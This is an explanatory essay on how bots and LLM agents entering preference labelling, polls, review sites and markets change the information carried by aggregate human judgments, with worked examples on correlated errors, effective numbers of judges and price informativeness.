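# How automated participants change the informativeness of human collective judgment

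## Human signals, and how automated participants enter them

Markets, elections, opinion polls, review sites and crowdsourcing projects combine many people's judgments into a single number or label, called an *aggregate human signal*. Examples include a share price, a vote share, an average star rating and the label most workers gave an image. People use these signals as evidence of what is true or what other people want, and companies use them to train and test AI systems. Some of the contributors are now programs. An *automated participant* is a program, anything from a short script to an AI agent, that trades, votes, rates, reviews, answers or labels in a system that people also use. Many run on *large language models* (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and can answer questions, write and, as agents, operate software. Whether the aggregate still carries useful information depends on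 what it was supposed to measure and how the programs entered the system.

### One label, from start to finish

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of answers so they can learn which ones people prefer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 40,000 such comparisons, assembled at NVIDIA. Two different models answer the same prompt, and three to five paid workers independently judge the pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They can also mark both answers as invalid, and they give a reason in a sentence or two. They may search the web to check claims but may not use LLM tools.

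The researchers then clean the scores. They discard any pair that a worker marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, they keep the three scores closest together, drop the pair if even those three are far apart, and otherwise round their average to a whole number. Simpler projects just take the majority vote.

Suppose five workers compare two explanations of a tax rule. Reading for themselves, they would give scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and −1. The closest three scores are the 1s, so the label slightly favours the second explanation. Now suppose two of the workers who would have given 1 instead paste everything into the same chatbot, which picks the first explanation, and both enter its verdict as −2. The scores become 1, 2, −1, −2 and −2. The closest three are now −1, −2 and −2, and their average rounds to −2, so the label favours the first explanation and the two workers who still prefer the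 second are outliers. Two copied verdicts out of five were enough to reverse the label because the cleaning step selects for agreement, and copies of the same verdict agree perfectly.

The label next serves as a training example for a *reward model*, a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual method. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into a probability:

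P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeled choice. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so a confident mismatch with the label shifts the model much more than a confident match. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. For the same reason, as Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer need not be correct, only better than the one beside it.

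In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it works the same way no matter who made the choice. According to the deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator or feedback system was going by. In the tax example, the reward partly reflects a chatbot's preference, so the trained model learns that preference even though the procedure is named for human feedback.

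### Target, informativeness and ground truth

The *target* of a signal is what people hope to learn from it, either a fact about the world or what some group thinks or wants. The signal's *informativeness* is the amount by which seeing it reduces uncertainty about the target. Information theory has an exact version. Write H(T) for the uncertainty about the target, in bits, and H(T|S) for the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. The difference is the mutual information:

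I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S)

A yes-or-no question with even odds holds one bit of uncertainty. A majority vote that is right nine times in ten, whichever answer is true, supplies 0.53 bits. One that is right seven times in ten supplies only 0.12, so losing twenty percentage points of accuracy removes more than three quarters of the information. A vote that is *wrong* nine times in ten also supplies 0.53 bits, provided the user knows this and reverses the answer. How much a person can learn from a signal therefore depends on what they know about how it was produced. A review site that hides how many of its ratings come from programs takes away some of that knowledge, even if the ratings are accurate.

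For ratings and other quantities, it is often easier to use explained variance, the share of the variation in the signal that comes from variation in the target. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, known as reliability in psychological testing, to data labelling. It treats each label as a true value plus an error. If the true quality of a city's restaurants has a variance of 0.3, and unrelated errors in the average ratings add 0.1, then quality explains 75% of the variation in the ratings. Estimating reliability from repeated answers can be misleading, because a program that gives each restaurant the same score every time will look extremely reliable even if its scores reflect its own scoring habits rather than the restaurants' quality.

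*Ground truth* means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or check a model. Quite different kinds of data can be used this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that the labels in a mathematical dataset are, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and an annotator may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

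### Facts, opinions and mixtures of the two

Lambert contrasts asking who is the president of the United States with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The answer to the first question does not depend on who replies. Theorems about the wisdom of crowds require questions like the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls such decisions "correctness-apt", and their correct answer must be fixed independently of the group, its discussions and its voting rule.

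A machine can be a juror under that condition. If a program identifies birds in photographs better than volunteers do, its answers can make the majority label more accurate, which helps anyone who wants to know the species. As with a human juror, the concerns are how often the program errs and whether it errs on the same photographs as the others.

With opinions, by contrast, who gives the answer is part of what makes it data. When a city asks residents whether they would accept a tram line through the park, the target is what those residents think. A language model can write a reply a resident might well have given, and might even guess the city-wide percentage. That guess has some mutual information with the target, but it is a forecast of the poll based on what people said earlier, and checking it requires a poll. The model's replies may miss a change of mind from last week that residents'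 own replies would show.

Chew and colleagues model the answer a person really holds about an item as a shared part plus a personal part, which is the stable way that person sees the item differently from others. The personal part is error when the question is factual, and a good aggregate averages it away, but in an opinion survey it is part of what the survey set out to find. A machine that answers in someone's name may match the shared part exactly and so give the right average, but the survey still loses the spread of views and any sign of a minority.

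The wording of a task often determines which kind of target a label has. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a written standard. For example, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" is descriptive, while "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with guidelines attached, is prescriptive. A machine that applies the guidelines accurately could help answer the second question but not the first, which is about a person's own feelings. If project designers don't specify which kind of labelling they want, the labels neither survey a range of beliefs nor apply one consistently, and no one can say whether a machine's answers would spoil them.

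Many signals mix the two kinds. For example, Perspective is a tool that scores online comments for toxicity, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Whether people leave is a fact that a website could check in its own records, and a program might predict it better than any panel of people. But only readers can say whether they find the comment disrespectful. A single toxicity label combines the two questions, so an automated labeller could predict departures better while displacing readers' judgments of disrespect.

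Restaurant ratings also mix facts and opinions. A diner might report that the soup arrived cold, which is a fact, and that the room felt cheerful, which is an opinion. A program that has never eaten there has no access to either. Even if it is generally accurate, it can't tell whether the soup was cold unless it has a record such as the kitchen's temperature log, which would make it a reliable source on that fact.

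Preference labels belong on the same list, because "Which answer is better?" covers correctness as well as tone and length. Wang and colleagues' workers searched the web to check correctness. Elections may be the hardest case. According to the encyclopedia entry, voters in a presidential election can be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and the ballot paper does not specify which. I think the fact/opinion distinction works in these cases only if we apply it to each part of a target separately. There may be no single answer to whether a machine could have supplied a label as a whole.

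### Replacement, assistance and reaction

Automation changes a signal in three ways. A machine answers in a person's place (*replacement*), a person answers with a machine's help (*assistance*), or people change what they contribute, or stop contributing, because machines are present (*reaction*).

| Route | Trading | Rating | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | An investor hands an account to an agent, which chooses and places the orders | A seller's script posts five-star reviews from invented customers | An agent completes a worker's whole batch of comparisons |
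| Assistance | A trader asks a chatbot what an earnings report implies, then decides | A diner notes some impressions and has a chatbot write the review | A worker has a chatbot translate both answers, then chooses |
| Reaction | A trader who expects to lose to faster programs stops researching small companies | A customer who takes most reviews for fakes stops writing them | A worker roughens their prose so that nobody mistakes it for a chatbot's |

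In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) draw much the same division for online experiments, calling the categories full delegation, partial mediation and spillover. They note that there is no sharp line between delegation and mediation. A worker who reads the chatbot's verdict and sometimes overrules it is getting assistance. By the fiftieth comparison the same worker may be copying the chatbot's answers, and the file of labels looks the same in both cases.

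Reaction adds no machine-made answers to the data, so deleting every such answer would not bring back the reviews that people never wrote or the research that traders gave up. Measures against one route can also worsen another. Rilla and colleagues caution that tighter controls on delegation may make honest participants more suspicious that machines are taking part.

*Contamination* refers more narrowly to machine-made answers in data that its users believe to be human. Openly replacing human answers with machine ones is not contamination. Developers often buy AI feedback deliberately because, according to Lambert, a human comparison costs about a dollar or more as of 2026, while a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are consistent but more biased. The same price gap gives workers an incentive to contaminate the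 data, since they could have a model make the comparisons and keep most of the pay.

AI assistance is harder to classify. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that each study has to specify its "target cognitive system" to determine when AI help should count as part of the normal background of human responding. Using a chatbot ruins the measurement in a study of unaided memory, but it would be odd to forbid chatbots in a study of how people now write job applications.

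### Where AI developers and the public rely on these signals

Labels are the simplest form in which human signals enter training. Workers sort examples, and a model learns to sort new ones the same way. Google's *When computers learn to swear* explains that Perspective began this way, scoring comments by how similar they were to ones people had called toxic or likely to drive someone away. Reward models extend the method to tasks where nobody can write down the right answer but people can compare two attempts.

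Oversight of AI also relies on human judgments. Visitors to Arena, a public leaderboard, compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie, and the votes help rank the models. Peer reviewers judge whether a claim about an AI system deserves publication, and buyers learn from customer reviews how a product behaves outside the laboratory. Polls and public consultations record what people want from AI. Developers sometimes use the results in training. For example, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, trained models on principles that outside groups drew up.

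A check on training data works only if it does not share the data's faults. If one chatbot's preferences have influenced both the training labels and the leaderboard votes, a model can learn those preferences and then score well because of them.

### What agents can already do

Agents are now capable enough to take part in most of these systems. Agents that operate a web browser can read a study's instructions, click through the consent form, fill in the questionnaire and hand control back to a person when a bot check stops them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine off-the-shelf agent configurations completed an entire survey unaided in January and February 2026, some using models that were already old. The configurations that relied on commercial services cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey, while those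 built from free components ran on a local computer and cost only the electricity. People had earned £0.75 for the same survey.

Researchers had attributed the apparent scarcity of such agents to low pay, the cost of deployment and the risk of detection. That cost has now largely disappeared, so the remaining deterrents are low pay, the risk of detection, identity checks and the honesty of many participants. These deterrents don't show how many agents are taking part, and field data are needed to establish how often workers use AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the alarm about survey bots as exaggerated so far and AI agents as a threat that is only now emerging.

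## What theory predicts for votes, averages and prices

Mathematicians and economists have long studied when combining many people's judgments gives a better answer than one person's. It depends on how the contributors' errors are related and, in markets, on whether gathering information is profitable, and automated participants change both.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result in 1785. It concerns a group that votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't change the probability that another is mistaken. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right rises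 toward 1 as the group grows (keeping its size odd to avoid ties). If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. Larger groups do better because their share of correct votes tends to be closer to 60%, and so is more likely to exceed half.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their votes still move together if something influences all of them, such as the same evidence, the same concepts or the heat in the courtroom. A chatbot that many voters consult is another such common cause. Suppose voters who are each right 60% of the time all start following a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. The majority is then also right 80% of the time, which is five percentage points better than independent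 voting for a committee of 11 but eighteen points worse for an electorate of 101.

A good average record can also hide a set of questions that most people get wrong. Suppose volunteers identify birds from photographs. Each volunteer has an 80% chance of being right on 90% of the photographs, but only a 30% chance on the rest, which show young birds that resemble another species. A volunteer is right 75% of the time overall, well above one half. Yet the majority vote of a huge crowd will almost certainly be right on the easy photographs and wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy stops at 90%. The encyclopedia entry describes a version of the theorem with this limit, in which a very large group performs only as well as its evidence allows.

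Partial copying does little harm below a threshold and a lot of harm above it. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². If p is again 0.6 and the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes in a large electorate is 0.6(1 − π), which falls below one half once π exceeds one sixth. Above that threshold, the electorate is right only when the leader is, so it is no more accurate than a single voter. The correlation between votes at the threshold is only 1/36, or about 0.028.

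If the common influence acts by degrees, there is no such cliff, but an error remains. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each judge a hidden score that is partly shared and partly individual. They derive the error rate of an infinitely large majority:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the scores correlate at 0.5, the majority is still wrong about 12% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge.

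Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that large groups can converge on the correct answer even when their votes are correlated. Under mild conditions and with a suitable voting rule, they do so if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Voters who influence only their friends and neighbours can meet this condition, because almost any two people in a large country are strangers. Voters who discuss the question can meet it too, as long as nobody is too influential. But if a fixed share of the public follows one chatbot, the average covariance does not shrink to zero, however large the population. Pivato also cites Dietrich and List's result that when all voters draw on a few unreliable sources, even an enormous electorate cannot be more reliable than those sources.

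Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. When five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time, whereas five copies of one such judge always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a unanimously correct panel from a unanimously mistaken one. They also calculate how often good panels should split. Among 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate, both sides get at least two votes on about 61% of questions, although the majority is almost always right. If 20 advisers of that accuracy rarely split this way, they may be providing far fewer than 20 independent judgments.

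### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

For averages, a formula from survey statistics measures the loss. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same items in the same direction. Take k judges whose errors all have variance s², and let every pair have the same error correlation r. Their average combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each with a weight of 1/k², so its variance is

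s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of judges*, the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as the group:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this reasoning in the 1960s to calculate how much precision surveys lose when interviewers question several people from the same street, whose answers tend to be alike. With a correlation of r = 0.1, 100 judges are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones. A million are equivalent to just under 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Language models often correlate much more strongly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding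 more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had studied the same problem for numerical estimates and found the upper bounds "remarkably low".

According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the 1/r ceiling on the effective number assumes equally correlated judges and is not a general bound. The number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with human labels on a reading task. The panel was worth 2.3 people when they measured how closely it reproduced the spread of human answers, and 4.2 when they measured how varied its errors were.

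The formula for this ceiling does not reliably predict how often a majority vote is right. In the opinion-leader example, a correlation of 0.028 gives a ceiling of 36 independent voters, and a majority of 36 voters who are each right 60% of the time would be right nearly nine times in ten. But if slightly more than one vote in six is copied from the leader, the majority is right only six times in ten, and if slightly fewer are copied, it is almost always right. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it describes the variance of an average, which can be small even when the average is on the wrong side of 50%.

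The formula also leaves out bias. If every judge overestimates every item by 5, the correlation does not register it and adding judges does not remove it. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, write out the whole error of an average of k judges:

expected squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

V is the variance of one judge's error around the shared bias, and γ is the correlation between judges. Only the last term shrinks as the group grows.

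### Replacing part of a crowd with copies of one model

Real crowds now include both people and machines, so the calculation should too. Suppose N people each estimate a number, such as next month's inflation rate, and the crowd's estimate is their average. Their errors are unbiased and independent, with variance s². A share q of them then ask the same model and submit its answer instead of their own. The model's mean squared error is M, which includes both bias and variability.

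The remaining (1 − q)N people each have a weight of 1/N in the average, so together they contribute (1 − q)N × s²/N², or (1 − q)s²/N. The copies all make the same error and have a combined weight of q, so they contribute q²M. There is no cross term, because the people are unbiased and their errors are unrelated to the model's. The total is

expected squared error = (1 − q)s²/N + q²M

Whether copies of a model make a crowd's average more accurate can depend on the crowd's size. Suppose s² is 100 and M is 25, so that the model's expected squared error is a quarter of one person's. In a crowd of 100, the people alone have an expected squared error of 1.0, and replacing 30 of them with copies raises it to 0.7 + 2.25 = 2.95. In a panel of five, the people alone have an error of 20, and replacing two of them lowers it to 12 + 4 = 16.

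The flip happens because people's independent errors cancel and the copies' errors do not. In a crowd of 100, cancellation has already removed 99% of a single person's squared error, so the model's error has to be compared with the remaining 1%. In a panel of five, much less has cancelled, so adding several copies of a more accurate contributor can still help. Replacement improves the average as long as q, the share of people replaced, is smaller than the human crowd's error divided by the model's. That ratio is 1/25 for the crowd of 100, so copies can replace up to four people without making the average worse. For the panel of five it is 20/25, or four people out of five.

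With these numbers, one answer from the model is as accurate as the average of four people's answers, since 100/4 is 25. Amin and colleagues found a similar ratio when they asked language models what percentage of women would find a given online comment toxic. A single answer was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments. They conclude that when a project can afford only a few human labels per item, the model may estimate the group's average better than those labels do.

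Human errors are rarely independent, however, which strengthens the case for replacing some people with copies of a model. Suppose the people's errors correlate at 0.1. The average of 100 people then has a squared error of 10.9, of which 10 comes from shared error that adding more people would not remove. If the model's error is unrelated to theirs, replacing 30 people with copies lowers the total to about 7.8. The copies add 2.25, but they reduce the weight on the people's shared error, cutting the people's contribution from 10.9 to 5.5.

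| Crowd | Error with people only | Share replaced | Error after replacement | Share at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, independent errors | 1.0 | 30% | 2.95 | 4% |
| 5 people, independent errors | 20 | 40% | 16 | 80% |
| 100 people, errors correlated at 0.1 | 10.9 | 30% | 7.8 | 60% |

The benefit in the bottom row depends heavily on the model making different mistakes from the people. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may well have picked up the same misconceptions. If the model's error correlates with each person's at about 0.15, the cross term adds 3.1 and the benefit disappears. At higher correlations, the mixed crowd is worse than the purely human one. Two models with the same M can therefore have opposite effects on the same crowd, so a model's accuracy alone is not enough to predict whether adding it will help.

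It also matters whether anyone knows which answers are copies. In the crowd of 100 with independent errors, deleting the 30 copies would leave 70 people with an error of 1.43, less than half the 2.95 with the copies included. Counting the model once, with about 5% of the weight, would lower the error slightly further, to 1.35. The harm in this crowd comes mostly from counting one opinion 30 times. In the panel of five, deleting the two copies would be a mistake, because the remaining three people have an error of 33. Someone who can't identify the copies can't delete or reweight them and has to use the plain average.

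If the delegators split evenly among m models with independent errors, the copies' contribution falls from q²M to q²M/m. With three models, the crowd of 100 would have an error of 1.45 instead of 2.95. Asking one model repeatedly does not achieve the same reduction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separate each answer's error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a random remainder, and show that the shared part passes unchanged through a mean, median or trimmed mean (one that drops the extreme values) of those answers.

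A median ignores how far away an outlier is, so it protects a mixed crowd when the copies are outliers, but not when the model's answer is plausible. Suppose a very large crowd has normally distributed human errors and 30% copies, and the model's answer is 5 too high. The mean is then 1.5 too high. The median is the full 5 too high, because about 48% of all answers lie below the model's answer and 22% lie above it, which puts the middle answer among the copies. If the model were wildly wrong, the copies would shift the median less than the mean.

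### Majorities of opinion

So far the group has been estimating a fact, but a poll measures what people want. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want a tram line through the park and 40% do not. If copies of a model that always votes no replace a random share q of the residents, the yes vote falls to 0.6(1 − q), which is less than half once q exceeds one sixth. The opinion-leader model has the same threshold because the arithmetic is the same. In general, a majority of share m reverses when q exceeds 1 − 1/(2m), so a 55/45 majority reverses at about 9% and a 51/49 majority at about 2%.

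These thresholds assume that supporters and opponents delegate equally often. If only supporters hand their ballots to the model, replacing 10% of the electorate produces a tie. An imbalance like this is plausible if, for example, younger residents are both keener on trams and more willing to use agents.

A model that forecasts the poll perfectly can also distort it. If it correctly infers that 60% of residents want the tram and fills in a ballot with the more likely answer, every copy votes yes. When copies cast one sixth of the ballots, the yes vote rises to 67%. The right side still wins, but the result understates the size of the minority. Amin and colleagues' models avoided this problem because they reported a percentage, which a ballot doesn't allow. What a model contributes therefore depends on the format of the question as well as on what the model can predict.

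Collecting more ballots does not remove the distortion. Suppose the organisers know that at most 20% of ballots come from copies, but not how the copies vote. A 50/50 result is then consistent with true support anywhere between 37.5% and 62.5%, and ten times as many ballots would not narrow that range. If the organisers learned the exact share of copies and how they vote, they could subtract those votes and recover true support, apart from sampling error.

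### Why prices cannot reveal everything

People can profit from errors in a price, unlike errors in a poll. Someone who knows that a share is too cheap can buy it, which pushes the price towards the correct value. This gives traders a reason to look for information, but the reason weakens as prices become more accurate. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives the standard account of this problem.

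A market price can't reflect everything that research could uncover, because research costs money. If it did, an investor who paid for research would gain nothing over one who read the price for free, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did research, the price would contain none of its results, and the first investor to do some would make a profit. Prices therefore settle where they are just wrong enough for research to cover its cost. They can stay wrong because some investors trade for unrelated reasons, such as a pension fund that needs cash, and other investors can't easily tell these trades from informed ones.

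A formula makes the argument concrete. *Speed Acquisition*, a later model in the same tradition, values an investor's research as

gain from research = (1/(2γ)) × ln(1 + h/τ) − cost

Here h is the precision of what the investor finds out, τ is the precision with which the price reveals the share's value, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose γ and h are both 1 and research costs 0.2. If τ is 1, research is worth 0.35 before costs, so it pays. If τ is 4, it is worth only 0.11, so it doesn't. The break-even point is τ = 2.03. If investors can freely take up or give up research, τ will settle at that value, however much remains to be discovered.

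Random answers dilute the result of a poll, but programs that trade at random in this market give informed traders more opportunities to profit, and therefore attract more research. If half of all investors do research at first, doubling the variance of uninformed trading raises the share to 71% and leaves τ at 2.03. This offsetting effect requires enough investors who are willing and able to do research. With much more noise, everyone would already be doing research and the price would start to become less informative.

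Programs that all misread the news in the same way are more dangerous, because their trades push the price in the same direction. But the q²M term from the mixed crowd does not carry over directly, because other traders can bet against a shared mistake, while a survey respondent gains nothing by noticing that the others are wrong. How much of the mistake remains in the price depends on whether any traders still know better and have enough money to hold their positions until the price corrects.

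### Acquiring information and incorporating it

*Speed Acquisition* separates two steps in price discovery. Investors first acquire information, and then their trades incorporate it into the price. *Price efficiency* is how fully and quickly a price reflects information that traders already hold. *Price informativeness* is how much the price reveals about future profits or other outcomes, including facts that someone had to seek out. Economists do not always use these terms the same way, but the distinction matters here because automation can improve one and damage the other.

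Suppose a fund spends $1.5 million investigating a company and concludes that its shares, now at $20, are worth $22. It buys a million shares over several days to avoid driving up the price. If nobody notices, it might pay $20.30 on average and make $1.7 million, or $200,000 after research costs. But if fast trading programs detect the pattern in the order flow (the stream of buy and sell orders) and buy ahead of the fund, its average price might rise to $20.80. It would then make $1.2 million on the trade and lose $300,000 after research costs. The price would move towards $22 sooner, but the fund may not investigate the next company, and that company's share price would then not reflect what the research would have found.

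A trader who reads order flow doesn't need to know anything about the company. The trader depends on other people's research and takes part of the return on it. An individual fund can partly protect itself by disguising its orders. The theory predicts the most damage where research is expensive and already earns little profit. *Speed Acquisition* cites Weller's finding that the growth of algorithmic trading has reduced long-run price discovery.

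*Speed Acquisition* instead models fast traders who do their own research. Investors choose how much to spend on information and whether to pay for speed. The fast ones trade in an early round. The slow ones trade later, after the early trades have revealed part of the investors' information, so they earn less from the same information.

Splitting investors into fast and slow groups can also make the final price less informative, even when nobody changes how much research they do. Each round of trading has its own uninformed trades, and informed orders stand out from them better when they arrive together. In the model, the precision that a round adds is proportional to the square of the informed trading in it. If all investors trade at once, they add 1² = 1 unit. If half are fast and half slow, they add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If 80% are fast, they add 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. As speed gets cheaper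 and more investors buy it, informativeness can therefore fall at first and then partly recover. Cheaper information can also reduce informativeness, because it may lead more investors to pay for speed, which splits the market further.

### Cheaper data, and managers who learn from prices

The opposing argument starts from the same equation. If the cost of research in the earlier example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the break-even precision rises from 2.03 to 4.5. A program that reads thousands of company reports overnight lowers the cost of research, so prices should become more informative. Automation can also make trading cheaper, for example when competing programs offer to buy and sell at closer prices. A fund that pays less to trade keeps more of the profit from its research.

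*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) models investors who search through data for variables that predict a company's profits. They try one candidate after another and stop when they find one that is good enough. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of each attempt, so investors hold out for better predictors and prices become more informative. The effect of more data is less certain, because it may bring better predictors within reach but may also add so many useless candidates that investors settle for worse ones. In an earlier model, which *Speed Acquisition* discusses, Dugast and Foucault argued that quick trading on early information can crowd out the search for more precise information. Together, the two models suggest that prices should become more informative where automation makes deep research cheaper, and less informative where it mainly helps traders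 act sooner on shallow information.

Whether an informative price is useful also depends on who reads it. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, review research on managers and others who act on what they learn from prices. They distinguish a price that forecasts a company's value from one that reveals something a decision-maker did not know. If a program trades on a company's official filing within a second, the price becomes a better forecast, but the company's managers wrote the filing and learn nothing from the price. They may learn something from a price that reflects trades by an investor who has spoken to two hundred of the company's customers. *Speed Acquisition* cites evidence that high-frequency traders constantly scan the US securities regulator's website for new filings, which contain the kind of information that is less useful to managers.

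When decision-makers learn from prices, their decisions can change the values those prices forecast. Suppose a company announces a takeover, and an analyst discovers that the deal would destroy $100 million of value. The analyst bets that the share price will fall. It does, and the board responds by canceling the deal. This prevents the loss, so the price recovers and the analyst may lose money on the bet. Analysts who expect boards to respond this way have less reason to investigate bad deals. The fall in price was a correct and useful warning, but a researcher who judged the price only by how well it forecast the company's later value would conclude that the market had been mistaken.

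### Raters and reviewers who are not paid

Most people who rate restaurants or review papers do not trade on what they know, so it is unclear how much of the argument about research costs applies to them. The comparison works best for professional critics, who pay for dinners and earn money from readers. If chatbots repeat a critic's verdicts without sending readers to the review, the critic is in the same position as the fund whose orders other traders detected.

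An ordinary diner pays for a meal in order to eat it and learns what it is like as a by-product, so writing a review takes only a few more minutes. Many people write reviews to thank a waiter or to complain, and neither motive depends on whether the average rating is already accurate. These diners don't profit from their reviews, so a crowd of accurate programs would not reduce their profit.

Diners who write reviews to help strangers have less reason to add a rating when a restaurant already has many. Suppose individual ratings vary independently around a restaurant's true quality with a variance of 1. The fifth rating lowers the expected squared error of the average from 0.25 to 0.20, while the 101st lowers it by only about 0.0001. A public-spirited diner might reasonably skip the restaurant with 100 ratings and review the one with four. But if 96 of those 100 ratings are copies of one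 program's verdict, only four people have reported on the food, and a fifth person's rating would still help readers who could tell the copies from the independent ratings. The copies therefore discourage the most valuable ratings, even when no money is involved.

However, leaving a decision to better-informed people can improve it. *Aggregating information by voting* describes an election model in which the level of participation that voters choose is optimal, even though the information of those who stay at home goes unused. Similarly, if an accurate program identifies birds for a project, a beginner who was mostly guessing may improve the results by stopping. This reasoning holds only if people have some idea of how much they know compared with the remaining contributors, which is harder to judge when many of those contributors are hidden copies of a program. It also doesn't apply to opinions,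 since nobody else is better informed about what the beginner wants.

Peer reviewers are more like the investors, because they have to do the research after agreeing to give a judgment. Checking a proof or rerunning an analysis can take days, and the reviewer gets little of the benefit. Pivato notes that voters in a larger electorate may free-ride on each other's efforts, and shows that a large group can still converge on the right answer if competence does not fall too quickly as the group grows. That result is about large groups, so it does not help a panel of three reviewers. If each of them assumes that another reviewer, or an AI system, has checked the proof, the journal may receive three confident reports on a proof that nobody checked. A reviewer who does find a mistake has more to write and, unlike an investor in Grossman and Stiglitz's market, earns nothing from finding it.

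## Laboratory markets with algorithms and AI agents as traders

In theory, automation could make prices either better or worse. Data from real exchanges can't easily settle which, because nobody knows exactly what a share was worth on a given day or what each trader knew about it. In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the asset's final payout, gives some traders hints about it, and then compares the price with the payout and with what the traders collectively knew. Human traders pool their knowledge only partly. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what individual traders knew privately.

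### Fast algorithms among human traders

Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, ran 600 markets with 220 participants. Each market had eight traders and lasted 100 seconds. A share would pay either 20 or 80, with equal odds, and five of the traders received an extra 10 for every share they held at the end, which gave them a reason to buy from the other three. Between 40 and 60 seconds in, a news item on every screen revealed the payout. Before the news, both sides could expect to gain from a trade at any price between 50 and 60. Afterwards, the range was 20–30 or 80–90. The researchers measured price efficiency as the proportion of trades inside the current range.

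In two thirds of the markets, an algorithm took the place of the trader with the most cash and shares. One version used only *market orders*, which accept an offer that someone else has posted. For example, if bad news cut a share's value to 20 while a participant was still offering to buy at 50, the algorithm sold at 50 before the participant could withdraw the offer, gaining 30. The other version used *limit orders*, which post an offer at a stated price and wait for a taker. It kept offers to buy below the share's expected value and offers to sell above it, and moved them as soon as the news came out.

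In all-human markets, 51% of trades took place at efficient prices. The share rose to about 65% with the market-order algorithm and 75% with the limit-order algorithm. Human traders' earnings hardly changed alongside the limit-order algorithm and fell by about 2% alongside the market-order one. The market-order algorithm made 49% more profit than the limit-order one, so a firm choosing between them would have preferred it even though it improved price efficiency less.

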